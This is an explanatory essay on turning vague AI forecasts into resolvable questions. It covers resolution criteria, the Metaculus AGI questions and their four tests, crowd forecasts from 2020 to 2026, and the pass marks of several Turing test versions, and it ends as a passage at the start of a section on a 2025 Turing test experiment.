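# Turning vague AI forecasts into resolvable questions: AGI, automated AI researchers and general-purpose robots

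## What it takes to make an AI forecast scorable

AI forecasting means putting probabilities or dates on future developments in artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns a few large, loosely defined prospects: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most tasks; AI that does the work of the people who develop AI; and robots that do many different physical jobs in places not set up for them. Forecasts appear in surveys, essays and company announcements, and on websites where people forecast for points or bet money.

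Many of these forecasts are as short as "AGI by 2027", which gives a date but doesn't define AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2027 one person points to a system that writes most software and passes professional exams, and another replies that the same system cannot run a small shop for a month. They know the same facts but mean different things by "AGI". Without a definition, no observation could show the forecast to be right or wrong, and the forecaster can pick a meaning afterwards. Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't help, because if ten people each have a different event in mind, the mean of their probabilities is not the probability of any one event.

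The remedy is to operationalise the loose phrase, which means replacing it with observable conditions. Forecasters call the written conditions resolution criteria. Forecasts can be scored only after someone applies these criteria and "resolves" the question to YES, NO, a date or a number.

A scorable forecast needs clearly defined terms as well as a date and a number. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that, as the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, and that an arbiter had to finish defining the bet before settling it. AI questions have the same problem, with terms that are harder to define. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list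 commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns that some of its entries look like forecasting questions but are unresolvable.

### The parts of a question

A resolvable question has an event, a threshold, a deadline, a source of evidence, a resolver, and a rule for cases nobody foresaw. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting site, cover all six in some form. Here is an invented example, starting from the vague claim that AI will take over truck driving.

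| Part | What it settles | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | Trucks carry freight on US public roads with nobody aboard and nobody steering remotely |
| Threshold | How much of it counts | At least 10% of long-haul truck mileage in one calendar year |
| Deadline | By when | A year no later than 2030 |
| Evidence source | Where the resolver looks | A yearly statistic from the US Department of Transportation |
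| Resolver | Who decides | The administrators of the site that hosts the question |
| Rule for unforeseen cases | What to do when the rest fails | If no such statistic exists, use industry estimates; if these fall on both sides of 10%, close the question without an outcome |

The writer has to fix all of this before anyone forecasts, since a later change alters what earlier forecasters were predicting.

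When a question fails, the evidence source is often the cause. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions about current affairs and resolved them some months later. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them by hand and found three that had to close without an outcome because the data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, and in the other two cases the named source did not publish the figure.

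A writer can guard against this by deciding whether the question is about the source or about the truth. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives an example of each. A question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about what the organisation does. A question on whether a year was the hottest on record "according to NASA" is about the temperature, so another good dataset would also do. Metaculus assumes a question is about the truth unless its author insists otherwise. It also discourages criteria that depend on somebody's exact words, because a public figure under pressure will often choose vaguer language. A criterion based on a company announcing that it has built AGI would depend on exact wording in this way.

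The time needed to resolve a question is also a practical limit. Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify it. In a check by Bosse and colleagues, resolving questions carefully by hand took an average of 13 minutes each, even with AI assistance. Such a time limit favours questions that someone can answer from a published table, but few of the things people want to know about AGI are published that way.

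The clairvoyance test is a quick check on all six parts. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what was meant. Metaculus credits the test to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting, though decision analysts had a "clarity test" long before forecasting sites existed. Howard (1988) wrote in *Decision Analysis* that its purpose is to make sure "we know what we are talking about". The Metaculus guidelines include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among their failing examples. A clairvoyant who could see every future computation would still have to ask what counts as a goal, and how to tell a supplied one from any other. When a question fails, the guidelines recommend several narrower ones on the same theme. The truck question above also fails, because if a remote operator takes the wheel for five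 minutes of a ten-hour trip, the clairvoyant would have to ask whether those miles count.

Passing the test shows that a question is clear. It does not show that the answer is worth having.

### Six ways a written question goes wrong

In 2019 the Parallel Forecast project released the AI Forecasting Dictionary, an open-source set of definitions for question writers to share. Its companion page, *Best practices for question writing*, lists six ways a technical question can fail to capture the uncertainty its author had in mind.

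The familiar problem is ambiguity, which arises when a term such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" has several meanings and the question doesn't specify which one is meant. *Open Problems* discusses four remedies for the Dictionary but doesn't settle on one: numbering the senses (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on), imposing a single definition, replacing the word with narrower ones, or arranging related terms in a tree, as programmers do with classes of objects.

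A question can be underspecified even when every word is clear, if its criteria don't cover an outcome that could easily happen. For example, a question might resolve YES if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article could easily find that the software is better in some domains and worse in most, and the criteria don't determine how the question should then resolve.

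A resolution is spurious when it meets the question's criteria but doesn't serve the question's purpose. The Dictionary's example is "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If the US government nationalised Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, and Ford happened to own a self-driving research division, the question as worded would resolve YES. Whoever asked it presumably wanted to know whether states would seize control of advanced AI, and they would learn nothing about that.

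Trivial pathways are harder to spot, since the question can resolve correctly and still have been useless as a forecast. One example is the date of the first superhuman Angry Birds program with no hardcoded knowledge. The game is a fair test of physical reasoning, but few people entered the yearly competition, and performance had declined over the years, so the date depended almost entirely on whether anyone with money and competence would work on it. Any benchmark that developers lose interest in has the same weakness. Another example is whether the computing power behind the largest AI experiment would ever go two years without growing 32-fold. A forecaster can answer that by counting how often anyone runs a very big experiment, without considering the economics that drive the trend.

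A threshold works badly if it makes the answer obvious or lets an unimportant exception decide it. World investment in AI research was certain to stay below $100 trillion in 2020, but a threshold between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have made an interesting question. Machines may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, if some odd occupation (the page suggests underwater basket weaving) is hard to automate for reasons nobody cares about.

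The Dictionary's entry for "automatable" shows how much such numbers affect a term's meaning. Under *Dictionary v0.3.0*, a job counts as automatable from the moment a machine does it better than an employee of median skill, "with 6 months of training or less", for at most 10,000 times what that employee costs. If the employee costs $60,000 a year, the machine may cost $600 million. The definition therefore marks when a machine becomes technically able to do the job, which could happen while everyone who holds that job stays employed. Somebody worried about unemployment would want a multiple near one and should expect a later date, perhaps much later. *Open Problems*, from the Dictionary's makers, notes this and suggests that writers treat such terms as functions with the numbers showing. "High-level machine intelligence" would become HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), for 95% of occupations, six months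 of training and 10,000 times the cost.

Even this entry has gaps. It is not obvious whether the six months of training apply to the machine or to the employee it has to beat. "Job" means an occupation on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics list, and the Dictionary gives "machine learning developer" as an example of something not on that list, so a question about automating AI research could not use the definition unchanged. The entry is usefully specific about trucks. Self-driving trucks that cannot load or unload would make most freight driving automatable, but not the work of a home-removals driver.

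Finally, a question can create bad incentives. If the world ends, nobody receives points for having predicted it, so forecasters get the best score on "Will the world end in 2024?" by entering the lowest probability the site accepts, whatever they believe. Questions about human extinction from AI have the same problem.

### The event and the answer

Forecasters commonly score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.108 on the questions that resolved in 2021.

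What the score rewards is a good forecast of the written answer, and the written answer is not the event. A forecaster who has a view about the event has to convert it:

P(YES) = P(event) × P(YES given event) + P(no event) × P(YES given no event)

Suppose a forecaster gives some AI milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline. The question's criteria are demanding, so if the milestone does arrive, there is only a 70% chance that they are met in time for the question to resolve YES. If it doesn't arrive, there is still a 5% chance that the question wrongly resolves YES. The forecaster should therefore give YES a probability of 31%, since P(YES) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31.

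Posting 40% instead only slightly worsens the score the forecaster should expect. Given their own beliefs, the expected Brier score rises from about 0.214 to 0.222, a difference too small to detect on a single question. Bosse and colleagues point out that, in general, telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes outcomes on many questions. A handful of AI questions is therefore too few to tell whether a forecaster was predicting the event itself or how the question would resolve as worded.

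The gap matters more to readers, because someone who sees 31% on a website can't tell whether the forecasters doubt that the milestone will be reached or doubt that the criteria will detect it. Some uncertainty remains even after the question resolves. With these numbers, a YES means there is a 90% chance that the milestone was reached (0.28 out of 0.31), and a NO still leaves a 17% chance that it was reached but the criteria missed it (0.12 out of 0.69).

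In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford, Dafoe (2018) asked for "accurate indicators", meaning targets that are almost certain to be met if the important event occurs and almost certain not to be met if it doesn't. In the formula, this means moving 0.7 towards 1 and 0.05 towards 0. When they reach those values, P(YES) equals P(event). Nobody has a reliable way to do both for the milestones people care most about.

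### Tight rules, loose rules and who applies them

Precise criteria make a forecast easier to judge and harder to dispute, but they may miss what people wanted to know. The Dictionary illustrates this trade-off with three questions. "Will there be a slow take-off?" is something many people want to know about AI progress, but it is too vague to resolve. Whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year is concrete, but the answer may be decades off. Whether, by the end of 2020, some program would match AlphaStar, a strong StarCraft II player, on less than $10,000 of computing is easy to forecast and check, but it has little to do with the original question.

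Question writers can also choose when to settle the details. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes two options. Writers can front-load their intentions by putting the details in the rules, or back-load them by stating principles and leaving a procedure to settle details as they come up. Back-loading requires a resolver whom people trust. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of experts, was one attempt to supply such a resolver. The AGI questions on Metaculus were instead front-loaded, with specific tests listed in the rules.

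The four sites that host most of the public questions on AI have made different choices here.

Metaculus collects probabilities instead of bets, and only its administrators can resolve a question. They liken the criteria to a legal contract and follow the written text where they can, because they think forecasters who read it carefully should not lose points when someone else interprets it differently. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question is flawed. The forecasts go unscored in both cases. For the few questions they consider most consequential, they name a person or panel in advance, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome.

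Manifold is a play-money market where anyone can post a question. Under Manifold's *FAQ*, the person who posted the question resolves it and is "free to use their judgment". James, writing for the founders in *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, explained that this was a deliberate break with older markets, which insisted on objective criteria. It allows questions such as whether the question's author will enjoy the metaverse. Moderators correct blatant errors, but Manifold tells them to leave a defensible decision alone even if the defence is poor. When a creator has vanished and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on an answer, or they cancel the market.

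Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency and has no resolver in the usual sense. Under its rules, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. A second dispute sends the matter to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote, and the easiest guess is usually that they will vote for the truth. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, found one case where the system failed outright. While Polymarket's staff were away, holders of YES shares pushed through a resolution that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States.

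Kalshi is a US exchange overseen by the federal derivatives regulator, the CFTC. Each of its contracts names a source. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the company determines the result from the contract's rules and that source's data. Kalshi's *Market FAQs* adds that some contracts can also pay out at the last fair price, which allows a market to end without a clear YES or NO.

None of these arrangements avoids the trade-off. A Kalshi market on the television audience for the 2025 Oscars was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi, as Alexander recounts, kept the first. Kalshi followed a precise rule, but people who had forecast the actual audience lost. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question on a peace deal with Iran stalled because its wording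 was looser. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that traders could not agree on whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" peace. Question writers who see such cases tend to add more rules, but these can create problems too. A contributor to the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that on Metaculus, where the rules are most exact, it is "not uncommon" for a technicality to make the official answer differ from the one most people would give.

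Only a minority of questions fail. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4% for those their AI agents wrote, though with only 100 questions checked, the plausible range is 1% to 8%. The comparison also favors the AI agents because their questions had at most about three months to run, while Metaculus accepts questions about events ten or more years away, and criteria are harder to write for more distant events.

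## The Metaculus AGI questions: a checklist of tests

The best-known crowd forecasts of AGI come from two questions on Metaculus. Each defines AGI by a list of four tests, all of which a single system must pass. Anthony (2020) posted the question with the easier tests, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. The question with the harder tests, which asks about "general" AI without the qualifier, followed on 23 August. Each forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines these into a median and quartiles (the dates by which the crowd sees a 50%, 25% and 75% chance).

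The first question was a response to expert surveys that disagreed by decades. Its background text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites one survey that put a quarter of the probability before 2040 and a quarter well after 2100. The question's author hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the range.

### The two lists

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
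|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with images and audio files allowed as well as text |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Average at least 90% across the subjects of a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
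| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, given only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding problems, with one attempt at each |
| Game or robot | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, using standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and without human control |
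| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which a player can wander for a long time without scoring, which makes it hard for programs that learn from the score. The Hendrycks set, usually called MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology.

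Both questions also require a "unified" system, integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. According to the text, this requirement is meant to exclude a system that is "simply … cobbled together" from one specialised part per test, not to add a test of introspection.

Either question can resolve on a public demonstration, or on a "confident credible statement" from a developer that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim under the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing settle it by majority vote. Under the general question, such a committee can also declare the criteria met without a demonstration or a statement. In both cases the question resolves to the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities,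 even if the ruling comes months later.

### Changes to the wording

The wording of the general question has changed since it opened in August 2020. It now cites the Hendrycks paper, which appeared that September, and describes the Ferrari kit as "circa-2021". People who forecast in August 2020 must have been working from different criteria.

A later change made the question easier by dropping a minimum score for each subject in the Hendrycks set. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold market that copied the text, preserves a version that required at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. On that set, the March 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. The minimum could have blocked a resolution because of errors in the test itself. Reviewers found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked,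 so a system that knew virology perfectly might still have scored below 75% against the official answers.

The weak question's limit on SAT exams in the training data also looks like an addition, because some quotations of the condition on discussion forums lack it. The limit was in the question by 2023. Its aim is reasonable, since a model trained on hundreds of SAT papers may recall answers instead of working them out. The question allows training on other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.

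### Which conditions AI has met

Metaculus still listed both questions as unresolved in July 2026, and there is no sign of a resolution since.

The Winograd schema test is the least doubtful of the weak question's conditions. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in March 2023, just under the threshold, and models several generations later would very likely reach it. The evidence for this is indirect mainly because developers have lost interest in the test.

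SAT mathematics is more awkward because the question allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, well above the 600 that the question gives as the 75th percentile for 2016, so AI has had the ability for years. But developers train large models on enormous collections of web text, which very probably include more than nine SAT exams, and they rarely publish what is in them. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition as written. To meet it, a developer would have to filter SAT papers out of a training set and then vouch for having done so, and it has no commercial reason to do this.

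Specialised programs have made good progress on Montezuma's Revenge, but not under the question's conditions. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further, needed 57.6 million frames to solve the first level. At 60 frames a second, that is about 267 hours of play, well over the question's 100-hour limit. The run also relied on domain knowledge, meaning that programmers had told the algorithm to track details such as the current room and the keys in hand.

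General-purpose models may be better placed because they start with general knowledge, such as what a key is for. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game that most human players never finish. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model built its own interface to the game and succeeded on its third attempt. The same model finished the puzzle game Portal in a day, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware). *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that started with nothing and killed the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours, after dying 605 times.

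These games are longer than Montezuma's Revenge and need more planning, so AI systems probably have the ability to play it. But the NetHack run used a text terminal, and the Minecraft agents wrote 2,783 programs for a software library that moves the player, so neither would count as playing from the screen with standard controls. The criteria also don't specify whether a model can be said to "learn" Montezuma's Revenge if it already knows where the rooms are from reading walkthroughs.

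The remaining condition is a Turing test. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed as Ambiguous in March 2025, but the weak question only requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so it doesn't depend on the contest. Metaculus administrators have read this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. AI systems have passed some Turing tests, so a resolver would have to decide whether any of those was strict enough.

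The Hendrycks set is no longer an obstacle on the general question, because leading models have averaged above 90% on it since about 2024. Current models could almost certainly meet the APPS condition too, although developers now prefer to report newer coding tests. Agents that can write and debug thousands of working programs in a day, as the Minecraft team did, should manage the kind of problems that companies set in job interviews. The threshold is higher than it sounds, though, because strict accuracy counts a program only if it passes every test case.

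The Ferrari kit is probably the main reason the general question is still open. The condition requires only an AI that can build the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the developer doesn't have to supply a robot. The AI has to read the guide, find and orient small parts, fasten them without breaking anything, and notice mistakes that may not show until several steps later. One success on this or a sufficiently similar task would be enough, but no widely known demonstration comes close. The kit is also getting harder to obtain, and the question now links to a copy of the publisher's assembly guides archived in January 2025.

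People have little reason to run the tests needed to resolve the weak question. Someone would have to test a single model on an old exam and an old Atari game, recruit judges for a demanding Turing test, and document the whole process. The Angry Birds question had the same problem.

### The slowest item sets the date

One system has to pass all four tests, so the question cannot resolve before the date when AI first passes the last remaining test.

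Suppose a forecaster gives each condition an 80% chance of being met by some deadline. If the four are independent, the chance that AI meets them all is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all four happen or none does, the chance is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if at most one can fail, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%. So saying that each is quite likely does little to narrow the forecast for the whole list.

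The true figure for AI tests should lie between 41% and 80%, because faster general progress brings all of them nearer. General progress helps with some conditions less than others. Better language models help with both Winograd schemas and SAT problems, but they help only partly with picking up a small screw, and they don't remove SAT papers from a training set.

Similar arithmetic applies to dates. Someone whose median is the end of 2028 for each of four independent conditions should give AI only a 6% chance of meeting all four by then, since 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Their median for the whole list is the later date when each condition reaches 84% probability.

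As AI meets the easy conditions, they stop affecting the forecast. A forecaster who is already 98% sure that AI will solve the coding problems learns almost nothing relevant from another leap in coding. Although its title is about general AI, the general question becomes mostly a forecast about a robot and a Turing test.

### The forecasts from 2020 to 2026

| When the crowd forecast | Weakly general AI: median (quartiles) | General AI: median (quartiles) |
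|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026, April 2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026, June 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028, June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026, March 2032) | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026, November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028, October 2036) |

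The weak question's early medians come from The Decoder, a technology news site. The 2020 figure for general AI comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which says the median was 50 years away at that time. The later figures are those Metaculus displayed. For example, the February 2025 forecast comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the August 2025 forecast comes from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

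The median forecast for weakly general AI changed most between mid-2022 and July 2023, when it moved nearly 17 years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that period. After that, the median mostly stayed about two years away: about 30 months in July 2023, 20 months in August 2025, and 24 months in both October 2025 and June 2026. Then the forecast date moved about nine months earlier within a few weeks, which left it 14 months away in July 2026.

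Over those three years AI systems went from writing short scripts to running unattended for a day at a time, so a median that stayed about two years away throughout is a little suspicious. Forecasters may have kept underestimating how hard one of the conditions was to meet. Or they may have come to think AI would soon have the abilities but kept pushing back the date on which anybody would demonstrate them. The 2023 median was January 2026, which passed without a resolution. One missed median is weak evidence about a crowd's skill, though, since half of all well-judged medians should come too early.

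The median for the general question has fluctuated more, moving from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025 and back to November 2030 by July 2026.

The lower quartile of the July forecast is September 2026, so the crowd gave a 25% chance to a resolution date no more than two months away. The rule on dates may partly explain why this is so early. If a committee decides in 2027 that a model from the summer of 2026 met the weak criteria, the question resolves to the summer of 2026, so a sensible forecaster leaves some probability on systems that already exist.

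Fixed criteria let different groups forecast the same thing. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions) put a 25% chance on general AI by about 2048 when they considered essentially these criteria in 2022. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting team with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Because the criteria were essentially the same, most of the 18-year gap must reflect disagreement about AI rather than different definitions, apart from whatever people learned in the intervening year.

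### Too strict, too lax, or simply narrow

80,000 Hours argues that the general question is both too strict and too lax. It includes robotics, where progress has lagged, so an AI that could do most remote office work or speed up scientific research might still fail because it could not put a model car together. But none of the tests requires a system to pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system could pass all four and be of little use in automating research.

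Both criticisms seem right, and they don't cancel out. The strict part raises the chance that transformative AI arrives while the question is still open, and the lax part that the question resolves when little has changed. The question therefore falls short as one of Dafoe's "accurate indicators".

The second criticism has lost some force since it was written. When language models could work unaided for only a few minutes, it was easy to imagine a system that passed every test but couldn't finish a day's work. Agents can now follow a plan for more than 24 hours, but the criteria still don't test for this. The longest task is probably assembling the model Ferrari, which comes with instructions.

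Some critics go further and say that the lists don't test for generality at all. They see four narrow tasks, and training a model for a narrow task is usually easier than building a general one. A company seeking publicity could tune one model on exam problems, pronoun puzzles and an Atari game, then announce AGI.

Defenders of the question point to its requirement that a single system pass every test. A system that can hold a hostile two-hour conversation, write programs and build a model car from a manual can presumably do a great deal else. This was a strong argument in 2020, when requiring all four abilities in one system seemed a fair test of generality because the best programs for games and for language were separate, and neither could do the other's task.

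The critics answer that a single neural network trained separately on four tasks would meet the clause's definition of unified, since it would have no detachable Atari module and could chat about its progress. They read the text correctly, but nobody seems to have built such a network, and the models closest to passing are general ones whose developers did not have the list in mind. The Turing test is also hard to train for narrowly, because the judge can bring up anything. The clause is therefore more useful as evidence of how a system will probably pass the tests than as a rule against cheating.

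Agents that write their own tools have made the clause requiring a unified system harder to apply. GPT-6 Astra played NetHack through software it had written for the game. If a model wrote a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge, or passed the Ferrari assembly task to another company's robot-control model, a resolver would have to decide whether that was one system using tools or several systems cobbled together. The question's text, written before this problem existed, gives no guidance.

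### What the forecasters are forecasting

Readers tend to take the medians as dates for AGI in the ordinary sense. In 2023, for example, The Decoder described the two forecasts as predictions about human-like AI that can flexibly solve challenging tasks. It is less clear that the forecasters mean AGI in that sense.

Some forecasters certainly read the detailed criteria. On Manifold, a trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on NO, citing the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. The median forecast on the Metaculus weak AGI question also suggests that forecasters pay attention to the criteria. People forecasting "weakly general AI" as a loose idea could have decided at some point in the past three years that it had arrived, but forecasters still place it in the future.

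Read literally, however, the SAT limit could keep the question open for decades if no leading developer ever certifies that its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A forecast based on that reading should have a very long tail. In July 2026 the crowd put three quarters of its probability before November 2029, so most forecasters must either have overlooked the limit or expect the resolver not to enforce it.

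Changes in the median forecast for the general AI question are also hard to reconcile with its literal resolution criteria. Between March and July 2026, the median date moved nearly two years earlier. Progress in robotics could justify that shift, but progress in coding or mathematics could not, because those conditions were already almost certain to be met.

The forecasts are best read as predictions of how the question will be resolved. A forecaster imagines a plainly impressive future system and asks whether the people resolving the question would accept it. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that some model will have all the weak question's abilities by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that, if so, somebody will demonstrate them and the resolver will overlook the SAT limit. Only the first estimate is about AI, but her forecast should combine both, which gives 48%.

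Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI once the general question has resolved. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", meaning that the creator would not be comfortable calling it AGI. But so little play money was at stake that the figure is closer to a few people's opinions than to a market price.

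The definition of AGI also affects forecasts that are dated from its arrival. Metaculus hosts a series of questions about the world "five years after AGI", with medians of 7.4% for annual growth in world output and 1% for human extinction. If AI takes over most office work in 2028 but no robot can assemble the model Ferrari until 2031, then "five years after AGI", as dated by the general question, will be 2036. That is eight years after the change that most people would have wanted to measure from.

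## Turing tests as the criterion for AGI

Both Metaculus lists include a Turing test as one of four conditions. Other question writers use it alone and count AGI as achieved when a machine passes a hard enough version. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, faced much the same problem. He thought "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game whose outcome anyone could observe.

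A Turing test suits question writers because its result is a count of verdicts, which they can obtain without defining intelligence. It is also hard to train a system narrowly to pass, because the interrogator can bring up any subject.

Turing left most of the details open, though. Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, only various tests that resemble the original game. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person and "aggressive probing" by an expert. The only standard Turing put numbers on is close to friendly conversation. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People who write AGI questions have wanted aggressive probing instead.

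### Four versions

The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, offered a silver medal that no program ever won. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the format from the 2018 rules.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet on its Long Bets site, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules.

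Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, wrote a third version for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Informed" means all the judges and human participants are experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to expose the machine and the humans to show that they are human.

The AGI countdown clock on Manifold's AI page uses the fourth version. It is based on *AGI When?*, a market on the year when an AI will exist that could pass a "high quality, adversarial" Turing test.

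| Version | Length | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal | 25 minutes per round, split between one bot and one person | Four | Four | Fool half the judges |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three, unknown to the judges | Fool two of the three judges, and match or beat two of the three humans on median rank |
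| Barnett's Metaculus question | At least two consecutive hours | AI experts, number open | AI experts, number open | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans |
| Manifold's AGI clock | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed; the text suggests Barnett's criteria or the wager's |

The wager requires the most work. In each trial, each of three judges spends two hours with each of four candidates, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials, so it needs at least 72 hours. A committee of three decides the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor (or people they designate) hold two seats and choose the third member together, so the third member will probably decide anything contentious.

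Some of the wager's wording is out of date. It defines a "Human" as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". Taken literally, this could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work, and the committee would have trouble finding judges by 2029. The committee will presumably apply the rule only to machine assistance during the interviews.

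Manifold's clock requires only a system *capable* of passing, whereas Barnett's question requires a credible published report that some AI passed, and the wager requires an actual session. A resolver could therefore accept a system without anyone having to organise a test, but would then have to estimate how a hypothetical panel would have voted. The clock's criteria are also marked as "still in draft form".

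### What the pass marks demand

Suppose an organiser runs Barnett's test with five human participants, one AI and four judges. Twenty percent of five is one, so a judge counts in the AI's favour if they rate it more human than at least one of the five people, and against it only if they place it last. The AI passes if two judges count in its favour, even if the other two identify it immediately and with complete confidence.

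That pass mark is lenient, and the demanding part of Barnett's test is the two hours with experts. A judge who was guessing would put the AI last one time in six. Even if each judge has a 50% chance of picking it out, the AI still passes with probability 11/16, or 69%.

The number of human participants also matters, and the rule lets the organiser choose it. If there is only one, "at least 20% of the humans" means that person, so half the judges must find the AI more human than that person. If the judges are guessing, the AI's chance of meeting this standard with each judge falls from five in six to one in two.

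The wager's pass mark is much stricter. If a computer imitates a person so well that the judges can only guess, suppose each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls only the last one a machine. The computer fails if two judges put it last, or if two or more of the humans get a higher median rank. Across all possible rankings, it passes in 9 cases out of 16 (56%), so a perfect imitation of a person would fail a single trial almost half the time.

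The published rules don't specify how to combine the three trials in a session. If one pass is enough, the perfect imitator's chance rises to 92%, and if it must pass all three, the chance drops to 18%. The committee will have to decide, and its decision could matter more than another year of AI progress. The Loebner mark has a milder form of the same problem. If four judges couldn't tell a bot from its human rival and had to guess, the bot would still miss the silver medal 31% of the time.

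### The Jones and Bergen experiment

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the first good evidence that a machine could pass a three-party test like Turing's. The journal version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

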